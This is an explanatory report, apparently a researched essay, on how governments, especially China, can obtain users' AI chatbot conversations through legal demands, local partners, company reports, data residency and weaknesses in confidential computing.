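Yahoo! China applied several of the more routine safeguards when it insisted on a sealed order and checked the data against the order's wording. OpenAI also requires formal legal process and provides only the data specified in it. Requests to OpenAI must name the responsible official, the account, the categories of data and the period. The notice for Shi's account included most of these details. Such checks catch careless or overreaching officers, but they don't stop a competent officer who is pursuing a journalist.

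Yahoo! China had no requirement for a judge's approval before it released emails, no human rights test, and no promise to warn the user. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data or, if the law forbids that, once the ban has ended. It may withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency when notice could endanger someone. Notice gives users a chance to challenge a demand in court. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, a *Stanford Law Review* article, reports that a New York defendant in *United States v. Kim* asked a court in 2026 to cancel a warrant for his ChatGPT prompts, and that prosecutors opposed him. However, gag orders that forbid notice are common in American investigations, and Pfefferkorn asked in 2025 whether OpenAI had ever fought one.

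In an emergency, OpenAI can disclose data without legal process if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The officer requesting the data has to explain the danger and why there is no time to get an order. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025, so it doesn't appear to accept officers' claims automatically.

Anthropic's policy is much shorter. The company requires valid legal process, may reject vague or overly broad requests, and notifies users of requests, with similar exceptions. It asks agencies seeking a business customer's data to approach the customer first. The policy contains no human-rights condition.

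### Does American law require a warrant?

OpenAI would have some freedom to change its warrant rule if the law did not require a warrant. The Congressional Research Service found in May 2026 that no federal court appeared to have decided whether the Constitution protects chatbot histories. It may not, because under a doctrine from the 1970s, people lose their constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for records of a phone's movements, partly because people can hardly avoid creating them.

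The Stored Communications Act may fill the gap, because it generally requires a warrant for the contents of electronic communications. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argued that both prompts and replies qualify. She pointed out that for more than 20 years courts have treated the traffic between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. Some courts have also counted search queries, which are much like prompts, as contents.

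The government has behaved as if Pfefferkorn is right. The FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, whose policy is looser than OpenAI's and refers to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Federal agents also cited the act when they applied for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, though Pfefferkorn admitted that they might have copied the citation from a template for email warrants. Her legal argument is strong even without that evidence, but no court has yet accepted it in a binding ruling.

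### Finding a user from a prompt

That OpenAI warrant came from an investigation by Homeland Security Investigations, whose agents were trying to identify the administrator of several hidden websites that shared images of child sexual abuse. They knew only his online username. In a chat with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies, which led to the warrant. In one prompt, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*.

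The agents asked a court to order OpenAI to find the account from which someone had entered this prompt around 18 April 2025 and received the reply he had described. The warrant required OpenAI to provide the account holder's name, credentials, session histories and IP addresses for that month. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. *Forbes* revealed the warrant in October 2025, after the government had arrested a suspect.

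This was a reverse search, in which investigators start with something a person did and ask a company who did it. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thought the agents had used the method properly, because they had good evidence that one particular person ran the websites, and the combination of prompts and long replies was so distinctive that it was unlikely to match anyone else. She contrasted this search with a demand for everyone who had searched for a street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

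She is concerned about the requests that could follow. If OpenAI could find one account from a prompt, it could presumably list every account that had entered a more common one. Such a list would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule that a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Google's experience shows how fast demands can grow after a company starts complying. Geofence warrants, which seek to identify phones that were near a crime scene, grew to more than a quarter of all the American warrants Google received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

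American courts haven't agreed on whether reverse searches are constitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was a "general" warrant, the kind of open-ended warrant that the Constitution forbids. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's location history from a company, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). But it left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in the case was reasonable.

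The ruling helps chatbot users somewhat, because it rejects the idea that people lose all privacy in data they share with a technology company. It doesn't settle how many innocent people a single warrant may cover. Before the decision, Pfefferkorn predicted that it would not resolve the matter for AI, because whoever disliked the result would argue that prompts differ from locations.

The Beijing State Security Bureau did not need a reverse search in 2004 because it already had Shi's email address. If it had only the text on Hong's website, and Shi had used a chatbot to tidy up his notes, it could have demanded the names of everyone who had entered a distinctive sentence from that text into a chatbot. This would have identified Shi, as well as any reader who had used a chatbot to translate the published version.

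### Reports that nobody asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic also report users on their own initiative, far more often than they answer governments. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house that passes them to police. That is about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports, most of which came from software that compares uploads with known abuse images, which leaves little room for interpretation. Another 2,018 came from software that judges whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse.

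American law requires companies to report such material when they discover it, but not to search for it. Companies have more discretion over threats of violence. OpenAI uses software to detect conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour and has staff review them. The staff may contact the police if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

That threshold was criticized in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent conversations. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its threshold. Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible, and that a user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before it would consider a report. It also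 said that it would have reported the account under the new rules.

OpenAI did report Darren Zhou, a user in Florida who repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. It contacted the FBI, which alerted the local police. They found that he had been sending the woman anonymous messages. Police arrested him in May 2026. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included stalking, and the court sentenced him to eight years' probation.

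The two cases explain why OpenAI faces pressure to report more people, and Zhou's former girlfriend was probably safer because the company reported Zhou. But a lower threshold for reporting will also expose more users who were venting, writing fiction or describing thoughts they would never act on. No judge reviews the conversation before the company sends it, which the Stored Communications Act allows in an emergency.

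OpenAI's criterion for reporting users is far narrower than China's rule for generative AI, which requires providers to report users who engage in any illegal activity. Both depend on software that scans private conversations and staff who decide which ones the police should see. A company that has built such a system to find threats of violence would find it hard to tell a government that the system can't look for anything else.

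Anthropic gives itself broader discretion to disclose user data. A version of its privacy policy from before the July 2026 revision, copied by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, allowed it to disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to prevent fraud or to protect anyone's health and safety, even if the danger was not imminent. Anthropic's transparency page gives the number of its child safety reports but not of its other reports to the police, and OpenAI has not said how often it makes such reports either.

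## Which AI conversations can China and similar states reach?

The Beijing State Security Bureau hand-delivered its order for Shi's account to an office in Beijing. It couldn't do that to OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither has an office in mainland China, but it could to Alibaba. Alibaba took over Yahoo! China's files in 2005, and this month it is due to start answering questions that iPhone users in China ask Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Whether the Chinese state can reach a conversation therefore depends on who processes and stores it, and that is often not the company whose name is on the product.

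### American chatbots that China doesn't have

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, along with Russia and Iran. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend the account of anyone who uses ChatGPT from anywhere not on the list. It also blocks people who pay with a card from an unsupported country, according to *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Google doesn't offer its main AI tools for developers in mainland China or Hong Kong.

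Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any business more than half owned by companies from a place Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, from using Anthropic's services, wherever that business operates. One of Anthropic's reasons was that China can compel such businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The company was mainly worried about Chinese military use and rivals copying its models, not about the privacy of people in China.

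These rules still affect privacy, because they leave China with almost nothing it can threaten the companies with. OpenAI and Anthropic have no licence, staff, servers or decryption keys on the mainland. If a Chinese agency emailed OpenAI a notice like the one for Shi's account, OpenAI could refuse without losing any business there. OpenAI's policy also makes disclosure conditional on human rights norms, which would give it a reason to refuse.

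Google, by contrast, announced on 16 March 2026 that it would open the Gemini web app to everyone in Hong Kong, with a mobile version to follow, according to Caixin Global's *Google to open Gemini to all users in Hong Kong* (2026). By the end of July it had added Gemini Spark, the agent that keeps login cookies for other websites, according to a *South China Morning Post* story cited in UDLAP's *Google makes Gemini Spark AI agent available to Hongkongers*.

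Google now stores the AI conversations of people in Hong Kong, who live under Beijing's national security law, and it has staff there. Its past conduct in the city is fairly reassuring, because none of the three requests it answered in late 2020 concerned national security. But the police had less to ask for then. A Gemini account can now hold 18 months of someone's questions, and Google hasn't explained whether anyone in its Hong Kong office could retrieve them.

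### People who use them anyway

RTÉ reported in September 2025 that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country and hides their real IP address. Developers there could also use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other software send prompts, until OpenAI cut them off in July 2024, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. Use of American models has continued, and in November 2026 TechNode reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was tightening its employees' access to Claude and to OpenAI's coding agent, even for those who paid for it themselves.

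The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). The report describes a banned account that OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports the user pasted in described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. In one case, operators had spread a fake obituary of a living dissident.

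OpenAI's investigators traced a hashtag from one of these prompts to posts on several websites, and a phrase from another to a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024. In a separate case, they concluded that a small group of accounts probably belonged to people in China, although the users had connected through VPNs. The users claimed to be based in Hong Kong, but they wrote mostly during mainland office hours and in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland but not in Hong Kong.

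Exposing a harassment campaign is a good use of these methods, but they would work just as well on a journalist in Changsha. A VPN would have hidden Shi's IP address from OpenAI but not his drafts, and someone who read them could probably have worked out his country and profession. He would still have been safer than he was with Yahoo! because the people reading his drafts would have worked outside China. In the harassment case, the user linked to the police was exposed because internal accounts of covert operations were on an American company's servers, where American agencies could demand them.

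### What the police can get without the company

When a company is out of reach, the police can still go after the user's end of the conversation.

The connection to ChatGPT is encrypted, so a Chinese internet provider can't read the prompts directly, but it may notice that a customer is using a VPN. Using an unapproved VPN can lead to a fine of up to 15,000 yuan. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that infers a conversation's topic using only the size and timing of the encrypted packets that carry a chatbot's reply. The software they trained recognised conversations about money laundering very accurately for many of the models they tested. OpenAI, Microsoft and some other companies then changed their services to disguise the pattern. A state that supervises every internet provider is well placed to try this method, although a VPN would probably make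 it harder and nobody has reported a government using it.

Seizing a phone is much simpler than asking OpenAI for data, because the ChatGPT app displays the user's saved conversations to an officer who has the phone and its passcode. Chinese rules in force since July 2024 set out how state security officers may inspect electronic devices.

In 2023 Chinese police made what news organisations widely reported as the country's first arrest over the use of ChatGPT. Officers in Gansu province had noticed a false story about a fatal train crash that more than 20 accounts had posted on a blogging platform run by the Chinese company Baidu. According to the *South China Morning Post*, they traced the accounts to a company owned by a man surnamed Hong, searched his home and computer, and detained him. He had used ChatGPT to produce versions of the story. The police did not need data from OpenAI, because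 he had published the story on a Chinese platform and they could search his computer.

Resellers are another weak point. People without a foreign bank card or phone number can buy access from someone who forwards their prompts to the American service. A reseller in China could keep a copy of every prompt along with the buyer's payment details, and would have to obey the same Chinese laws as other companies there. The American companies' restrictions probably make this worse, because users who could open an account directly would have less need for a reseller.

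### Foreign products that use Chinese AI

Apple plans to release its first AI features for mainland users in December with the iOS 27.3 iPhone update, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) reported that developers have been able to test them since 4 November.

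*刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes how the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence works. Apple's own model runs on the phone and handles tasks such as translation and removing strangers from photos. Apple says it can't access the personal data involved. Harder questions, longer writing tasks and many requests about images go to Alibaba's AI model, Qwen, which fills the role ChatGPT has on iPhones elsewhere. Baidu handles searches that start from a picture. MacDailyNews, an Apple fan site, reports that cloud requests go to servers in China instead of Private Cloud Compute, the system Apple designed so that even its own staff couldn't read what users send.

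Apple should have little to hand over from the first part of this system, because the processing happens on the phone. The phone also downloads a "security mechanism" from a local company to filter content. TechNode reported that code developers found in a test version in August indicated that users' requests would not reach that company or Apple. If the finished version works this way, the filter can block a request without reporting it. TOM-Skype's users believed the same of their filter, but it was secretly copying messages to a server. The iPhone's filter also updates automatically, so its behaviour could change after installation.

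Chinese police can reach anything sent to Qwen, because its owner, Alibaba, is a Chinese company with its staff and servers in China. Users can choose whether to turn Qwen on, and Siri can pass on a question only with their consent. Alibaba has promised not to train its models on their requests or the replies, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026), but that promise doesn't require it to delete them. People who sign in with a Qwen account can look up their past requests in the Qwen app, so Alibaba must be storing those requests and linking them to the account. Users who sign in through Apple can hide their email address from Alibaba, which would make the records harder to tie to a name, though not necessarily for police who can also ask Apple.

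Apple now has more to lose in China than before. 王 (2026) reported in *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果* that a subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), holds the government registration for the service. Regulators granted the registration only in July 2026 and could withdraw it. Apple could become the first foreign company allowed to run its own AI model in the country, according to a Reuters report summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026).

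An iPhone bought in mainland China keeps the Chinese version even when its owner takes it abroad, so a student who moves from Shanghai to Boston still sends her harder questions to Alibaba if she has Qwen turned on. If the police ask Alibaba for those questions, the request may never appear in Apple's transparency report.

Microsoft has used a Chinese partner for much longer. 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company, runs a separate version of Microsoft's cloud on the mainland and signs the contracts with customers. When OpenAI cut off developers in China in 2024, Microsoft published a guide to moving to 21Vianet's equivalent service, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. Customers in Hong Kong could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's own cloud. The mainland police can order 21Vianet to hand over the prompts of a business that followed the guide, much as they can order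 Apple's partner GCBD to hand over iCloud files. The business's employees and customers might not know that it had switched services.

Foreign carmakers also rely on Chinese AI. Mercedes-Benz is putting Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, into its updated E-Class, TechNode reported in November 2026. Tesla's Chinese terms of use named Doubao and DeepSeek in 2025, and BMW announced that year that it would use DeepSeek in its Chinese cars. An assistant in a car can hear passengers who never agreed to its terms, and the car records where it has been. Tesla announced in 2021 that it would store data from cars sold on the mainland in a data centre there. An officer could therefore ask the carmaker's Chinese subsidiary where a car went and the AI supplier what people said to the assistant, if either company had kept the data.

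### Chinese chatbots used abroad

DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, said in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, including prompts, uploaded files and IP addresses. Article 35 of the Data Security Law makes no exception for foreigners' data, so a user in Milan or Seoul has no more legal protection from the Chinese police than a user in Changsha. Users abroad are much harder to arrest unless they travel to China, but the police may be able to pressure their relatives there.

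Three regulators objected within months, each for a different reason:

- **Italy.** In January 2025 the data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it collected and where it kept the data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority found this answer completely inadequate and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.
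- **South Korea.** In April 2025 the privacy commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. It had passed the text of prompts to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of ByteDance. DeepSeek said this was for security and to improve the service, and stopped doing it that month.
- **Germany.** In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. DeepSeek had not convinced her that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the European Union. She pointed to the Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access to data that Chinese companies hold.

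The Korean finding is the most informative because the commission established where the prompts went. A Korean user who had read about DeepSeek would not have guessed that a second Chinese company was receiving their questions, and Chinese police could have asked either company for them. None of the three regulators reported that the Chinese government had obtained a conversation.

These concerns apply to DeepSeek's app and website, but not to every use of its models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and a person who runs one on their own computer sends nothing to China. The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described police teams running DeepSeek and Qwen on their own equipment. An American company can also host a DeepSeek model on its own servers, in which case American law governs most demands for the prompts.

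Some Chinese AI companies serve foreign customers through subsidiaries in Singapore. Whether this protects users depends on who can open their accounts. The best guide is a case from May 2025, when the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for unlawfully transferring European users' data to China. TikTok kept the data on servers in the United States and Singapore, but staff in China could view it remotely, which European law treats as a transfer. TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected when staff in China opened it. In its own review, TikTok had found that Chinese laws on intelligence, espionage and cybersecurity differed significantly from European standards.

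TikTok said that it would appeal, and that it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data. The commission did not find that it had received one. But TikTok had also told the inquiry for years that it stored no European data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had discovered some there.

In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees, some of them in China, had looked up the IP addresses of journalists who used TikTok. The employees wanted to find out whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff suspected of leaking to them. They were acting for the company, without any order from the police.

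Remote access is a risk for American companies too. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department systems, supervised by American staff who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft stopped the practice for the department within days. Even if an AI company keeps all its servers in Virginia, the Chinese government could pressure an engineer in China who is allowed to open users' logs.

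### Data centres in the Gulf and India

AI companies are now building or renting data centres in states where they previously had only users. A data centre can run a model without storing conversations, but the companies also offer data residency, which lets customers choose which country or region to store their data in.

OpenAI offered business customers the choice to store their data in their own country in India in May 2025 and in the United Arab Emirates that November. Ordinary ChatGPT users don't have this choice. The offer covers stored data, but OpenAI may still process a prompt in another country. Google gives organisations a narrower choice for Gemini, between the European Union and the United States, according to Tax Heal's *Data regions support for the Gemini app now available* (2026).

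The CLOUD Act applies to an American provider wherever it keeps the data, so storing data locally does not put it beyond the reach of American demands. An Emirati company that stores its ChatGPT logs in the Emirates has therefore added a second government that can demand them. The company's management may be content with this, but it could expose an employee who has used the company's account to draft a complaint about the Emirati government.

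The Emirates imprison people for what they write. Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist, received a ten-year sentence in 2018 over social media posts. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a large data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI would operate with Oracle, an American cloud company. G42's chairman at the time, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the country's national security adviser. The announcement covered investment, computing power and American government support, but not which company would have to answer an Emirati order for stored conversations or who would hold the decryption keys. If G42 owns only the building and machines, and OpenAI keeps the keys abroad, a raid might yield nothing readable. If the keys are in Abu Dhabi, the arrangement would resemble Apple's in Guizhou.

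India is a democracy with independent courts, and companies sue its government, as WhatsApp did in 2021 over a rule that would have made it trace who first sent a message. But under Section 69 of the Information Technology Act, senior officials can order a company to intercept or decrypt data without going to a judge. Anyone who fails to assist risks up to seven years in prison, a far heavier penalty than the fines in China's Data Security Law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up offices in India, so their employees there now face this risk. Storing an Indian company's Claude or ChatGPT logs abroad protects them less if someone in New Delhi or Bengaluru can open them.

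A government can also reach data through a company's staff in other countries. In 2019, American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with spying for Saudi Arabia. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, an engineer in California, had allegedly looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of Saudi dissidents. He fled to Saudi Arabia before he could be tried. A jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. Saudi Arabia could offer employees money, so it didn't need a local office to raid or a law to cite. An AI company's conversation logs would be at least as tempting to a government as Twitter's user data.

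### Known disclosures and possible ones

As of December 2026, no public case like Shi's involves a foreign AI company. Nobody has shown that such a company gave a user's conversations to the Chinese authorities, or that a Chinese court used such conversations to imprison someone for political speech.

| Arrangement | What the state could reach | What a demand could obtain | Known disclosure of conversations |
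| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT or Claude used from the mainland | The user's devices and connection; any reseller | Little from the company; saved chats from a seized phone | None by the companies |
| Gemini in Hong Kong | Google's staff | Account records; conversations if local staff can open them | None known |
| Apple's model on a mainland iPhone | The phone; Apple's subsidiary | Mostly what is on the phone | Public release due this month |
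| Qwen on a mainland iPhone | Alibaba's staff, servers and any keys | Stored requests and account details | Public release due this month |
| Microsoft's cloud run by 21Vianet | 21Vianet's staff, servers and any keys | Business customers' stored prompts | None known |
| Chinese AI in foreign cars | Carmaker's subsidiary; AI supplier | Stored voice requests and locations | None known |
| DeepSeek's app used abroad | DeepSeek's staff, servers and any keys | Prompts, files, IP addresses | Alleged, without published evidence |
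| Business data stored in India or the Emirates | Servers; local staff or partners | Stored conversations, if someone there can decrypt them | None known |

An unnamed senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance network. The official published no evidence, and the American government had an interest in discouraging people from using a Chinese rival. The claim is plausible, because DeepSeek could hardly refuse a proper demand from Beijing. But "user information and statistics" could mean anything from a count of users to their conversations.

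The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no disclosure has happened. State security officers served their first known notice on Yahoo!'s Beijing office in April 2002, but the public didn't learn of any such disclosure until September 2005. Chatbots have been in wide use for only four years, and the foreign product that will send the most mainland users' questions to a Chinese company's servers hasn't been publicly released yet. A Chinese court could also convict someone based on chatbot logs without publishing its verdict.

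A more reassuring explanation for American chatbots is that the companies holding the most conversations have stayed out of mainland China, so the police there have had little reason to ask them for anything. That explanation doesn't cover Alibaba or DeepSeek.

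## Can storage abroad, deletion or encryption keep AI logs from a government?

OpenAI and Anthropic can ignore a Chinese evidence notice because they have nobody in mainland China to receive it. They can't do this in India, where both have offices, or in the United States, where both have their headquarters. A company within a government's reach can still protect its users if it has no logs or can't read the ones it has. But officials can also order it to record a user's future conversations, and many protections that work for old conversations don't work against such an order.

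### Storage abroad

Storing logs abroad separates the people a government can arrest from the people who can open the data. Police who raid a local server room won't find the logs, and an order served on a local office won't produce them as long as nobody there can open users' accounts. Microsoft's Hotmail and Google's Gmail are the best evidence that this worked against China, though the evidence is thin.

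Storing data abroad doesn't protect it from the government of the country where it is stored, or of the country where the parent company is based. It also fails if local employees can access the data remotely, as TikTok's staff in China could.

A government can require a company to have a local office or a designated employee before it demands any data. China wanted Zoom to name an employee who would handle police demands. Russia passed a law in 2021 that requires large foreign websites to open a local branch. India's rules from the same year require large social media companies to employ a compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution. A company that refuses such a demand risks losing access to that country's market.

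### Deleting conversations, or never storing them

A short retention period limits how far back an order can reach. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed the messaging service Signal for a user's records. Signal could supply only the date the account opened and the date it last connected, because it kept almost nothing else.

Few chatbots delete quickly enough to protect someone in Shi's position. The State Security Bureau delivered its order less than two days after he sent his email. A chatbot company that takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, or keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, would probably still have had his notes. Quick deletion would have protected Shi's older emails but not the one the police were investigating.

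OpenAI and some other companies go further by offering certain business customers zero-retention contracts, under which the company processes a prompt in memory and does not save it. When a New York court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ordinary users' chats in 2025, the order did not affect customers with these contracts, because OpenAI had no saved prompts of theirs to preserve.

But even under a zero-retention contract, the company's servers process every prompt, so the company could record them, and a valid order overrides the contract. ProtonMail did not log IP addresses by default, but the Swiss authorities ordered it to start logging them for one account. Local police could also seize any copies the customer keeps, such as reporters' prompts stored on a server in a newspaper's office.

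### Hiding who wrote a conversation

A company can also process conversations without knowing whose they are. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) each describe a system the company has built to do this for some of its AI features. The user's phone sends its request through a relay run by another company. That company can see the phone's IP address but can't read the request, and the AI company receives the request with only the relay's address. Instead of logging in, the phone sends an anonymous token that proves the phone belongs to a genuine customer without revealing which one.

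With such a system, a company can't answer an order for everything a named user wrote. A government that could compel both companies might try to match requests by the times they passed through each one. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found that timing differences might reveal a particular user under certain conditions. They rated the flaw hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from so many users made it difficult to match a request to a person.

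If the company stores the text, removing the user's name may not protect them. A search for a distinctive sentence would still find the conversation, and its contents may be enough to identify the author. For example, only a handful of people had heard the summary that Shi wrote down.

### Why end-to-end encryption isn't enough

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message. WhatsApp uses this encryption, so it cannot read the messages it carries.

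In a chatbot conversation, the recipient of the user's messages is the company's computer. A model can't turn notes into an article without reading them, so some machine must decrypt the notes. Whoever controls that machine can copy them. Apple concluded that the need for unencrypted access "precludes the use of end-to-end encryption" for AI in the cloud.

Two cryptographic methods could, in theory, get around this. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Multi-party computation splits the work between several companies so that none of them sees the whole prompt. Both can handle simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature. But Anderson and colleagues estimated that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than such tasks, and expected neither method to be practical for the foreseeable future.

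A service can still protect saved conversations by encrypting them, once the model has replied, with a key that only the user holds. Proton, the company behind ProtonMail, stores chats this way for its chatbot, Lumo. If a government ordered a company to hand over old conversations stored like this, the company could provide only text that it can't read. But the company's servers still receive each new prompt in readable form, so it could obey an order to start copying new prompts.

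### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect the prompt while the model processes it, using hardware designed to prevent even the company running the machine from seeing the data.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for an iPhone. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the system powers Pixel phone features such as suggestions and summaries of recordings. Meta first used Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies. In May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, a full chatbot that runs on the same system and doesn't save conversations. PPC Land (2026) reported Meta's argument that other apps' incognito modes "can still see the questions coming in and the answers going out".

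The three systems differ in detail, but a request to Apple's or Meta's goes through roughly these steps:

1. A server starts up with a sealed area, often called an enclave. The hardware keeps the area separate from the rest of the machine, and staff have no way to log in to it.
2. The hardware calculates a digest of the software in the enclave. A digest is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The hardware signs the digest with a secret key, and this signed proof of which software is running is called an attestation.
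3. The user's phone checks the signature. It also checks that the digest appears in a public log of the company's software. If either check fails, the phone doesn't send the prompt.
4. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The relay and the company's other servers pass it along without being able to read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and sends back an encrypted reply. It then deletes the conversation.

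The public log is necessary because an attestation proves only which software is running, and that software could still copy prompts. The company can't remove an entry from the log unnoticed, and outside researchers can inspect the software each entry identifies, so releasing a version that saved prompts would leave evidence.

The companies differ in how much they let outsiders check. Apple promises to publish every version of the software within 90 days. Cloudflare, an American internet company, keeps Meta's log, and Meta gives approved researchers access to its programs but not to its AI models or the standing instructions it gives them. Google published digests from the start, but in November 2025 it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestations. NCC Group (2025), which also audited Meta's system, noted that outsiders could verify it fully only if every file were open-source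 and covered by attestation.

None of the three systems is supposed to keep a copy of the conversation. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging tool, and they discard the encryption keys to their data storage every time they restart. Meta's servers don't keep earlier messages, so the user's phone has to resend them with each new prompt. A company ordered to hand over last month's conversations should therefore have none to produce, although the user's phone may still hold them.

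Web searches are an exception. If an answer requires current information, Meta's model writes a search query and sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users turn searching off. But a 100-character query could still quote a revealing phrase from a secret directive.

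### Weaknesses in confidential computing

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that breaks the protection in Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server to attach a device that monitors traffic between the processor and its memory. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also control the server's operating system, but the attack is cheap and takes about three minutes.

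The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers had extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines and had used such keys to get around Nvidia's protection for AI chips. Someone with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. That computer could then pass every check a phone makes, and someone could read the prompt the phone sends. Two similar attacks on older memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, had come out a few weeks earlier. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the flaw behind TEE.fail.

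An ordinary criminal would struggle to get inside a large data centre and control a server, but a host state could send police with an order and compel the operator's staff to cooperate. State employees already manage the computers that hold Apple's iCloud files in Guizhou.

Apple designed its system with such attackers in mind. The company photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and fits a switch that detects tampering. Each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers, and the system that assigns them isn't given the user's identity. Someone who took over a single server would get only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose. This should make it hard to spy on one journalist, but it is less useful against a state that controls a whole data centre and is willing to collect everyone's prompts.

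In 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel and Nvidia hardware with the kinds of protection that TEE.fail had defeated. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two further safeguards. Apple keeps a permanent register of the Google hardware it uses, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so a thief would need more than one stolen key. No government is publicly known to have broken into any of these systems.

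Meta admits that the Nvidia chips it uses don't encrypt their own memory, though it argues that the chips' design makes the memory hard to read. Meta also says it doesn't try to defend against someone working with its hardware suppliers. Those suppliers, AMD and Nvidia, are American, so the American government is the best placed to ask for their help. NCC Group observed that Meta's guarantees mainly depend on AMD and Nvidia technologies with "imperfect track records".

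Anderson and colleagues found that Google's system strongly protects user data from a rogue employee, but that the data could still be exposed if Google "as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google designs the AI chips and runs the internal service that controls which servers are trusted, so it could approve a server that copies prompts. The auditors considered this unavoidable. A government order is addressed to the whole organisation, so the system is weakest against the kind of demand that Yahoo! received.

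Apple and Meta would find it harder to obey such an order secretly, because they would have to put the altered software in a public log. But they also write the phone software that checks the log. A government could order them to update that software to send a second copy of each prompt elsewhere. Researchers would have a good chance of noticing if every user received the update, but less chance if only a few did.

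### Models on the user's own device

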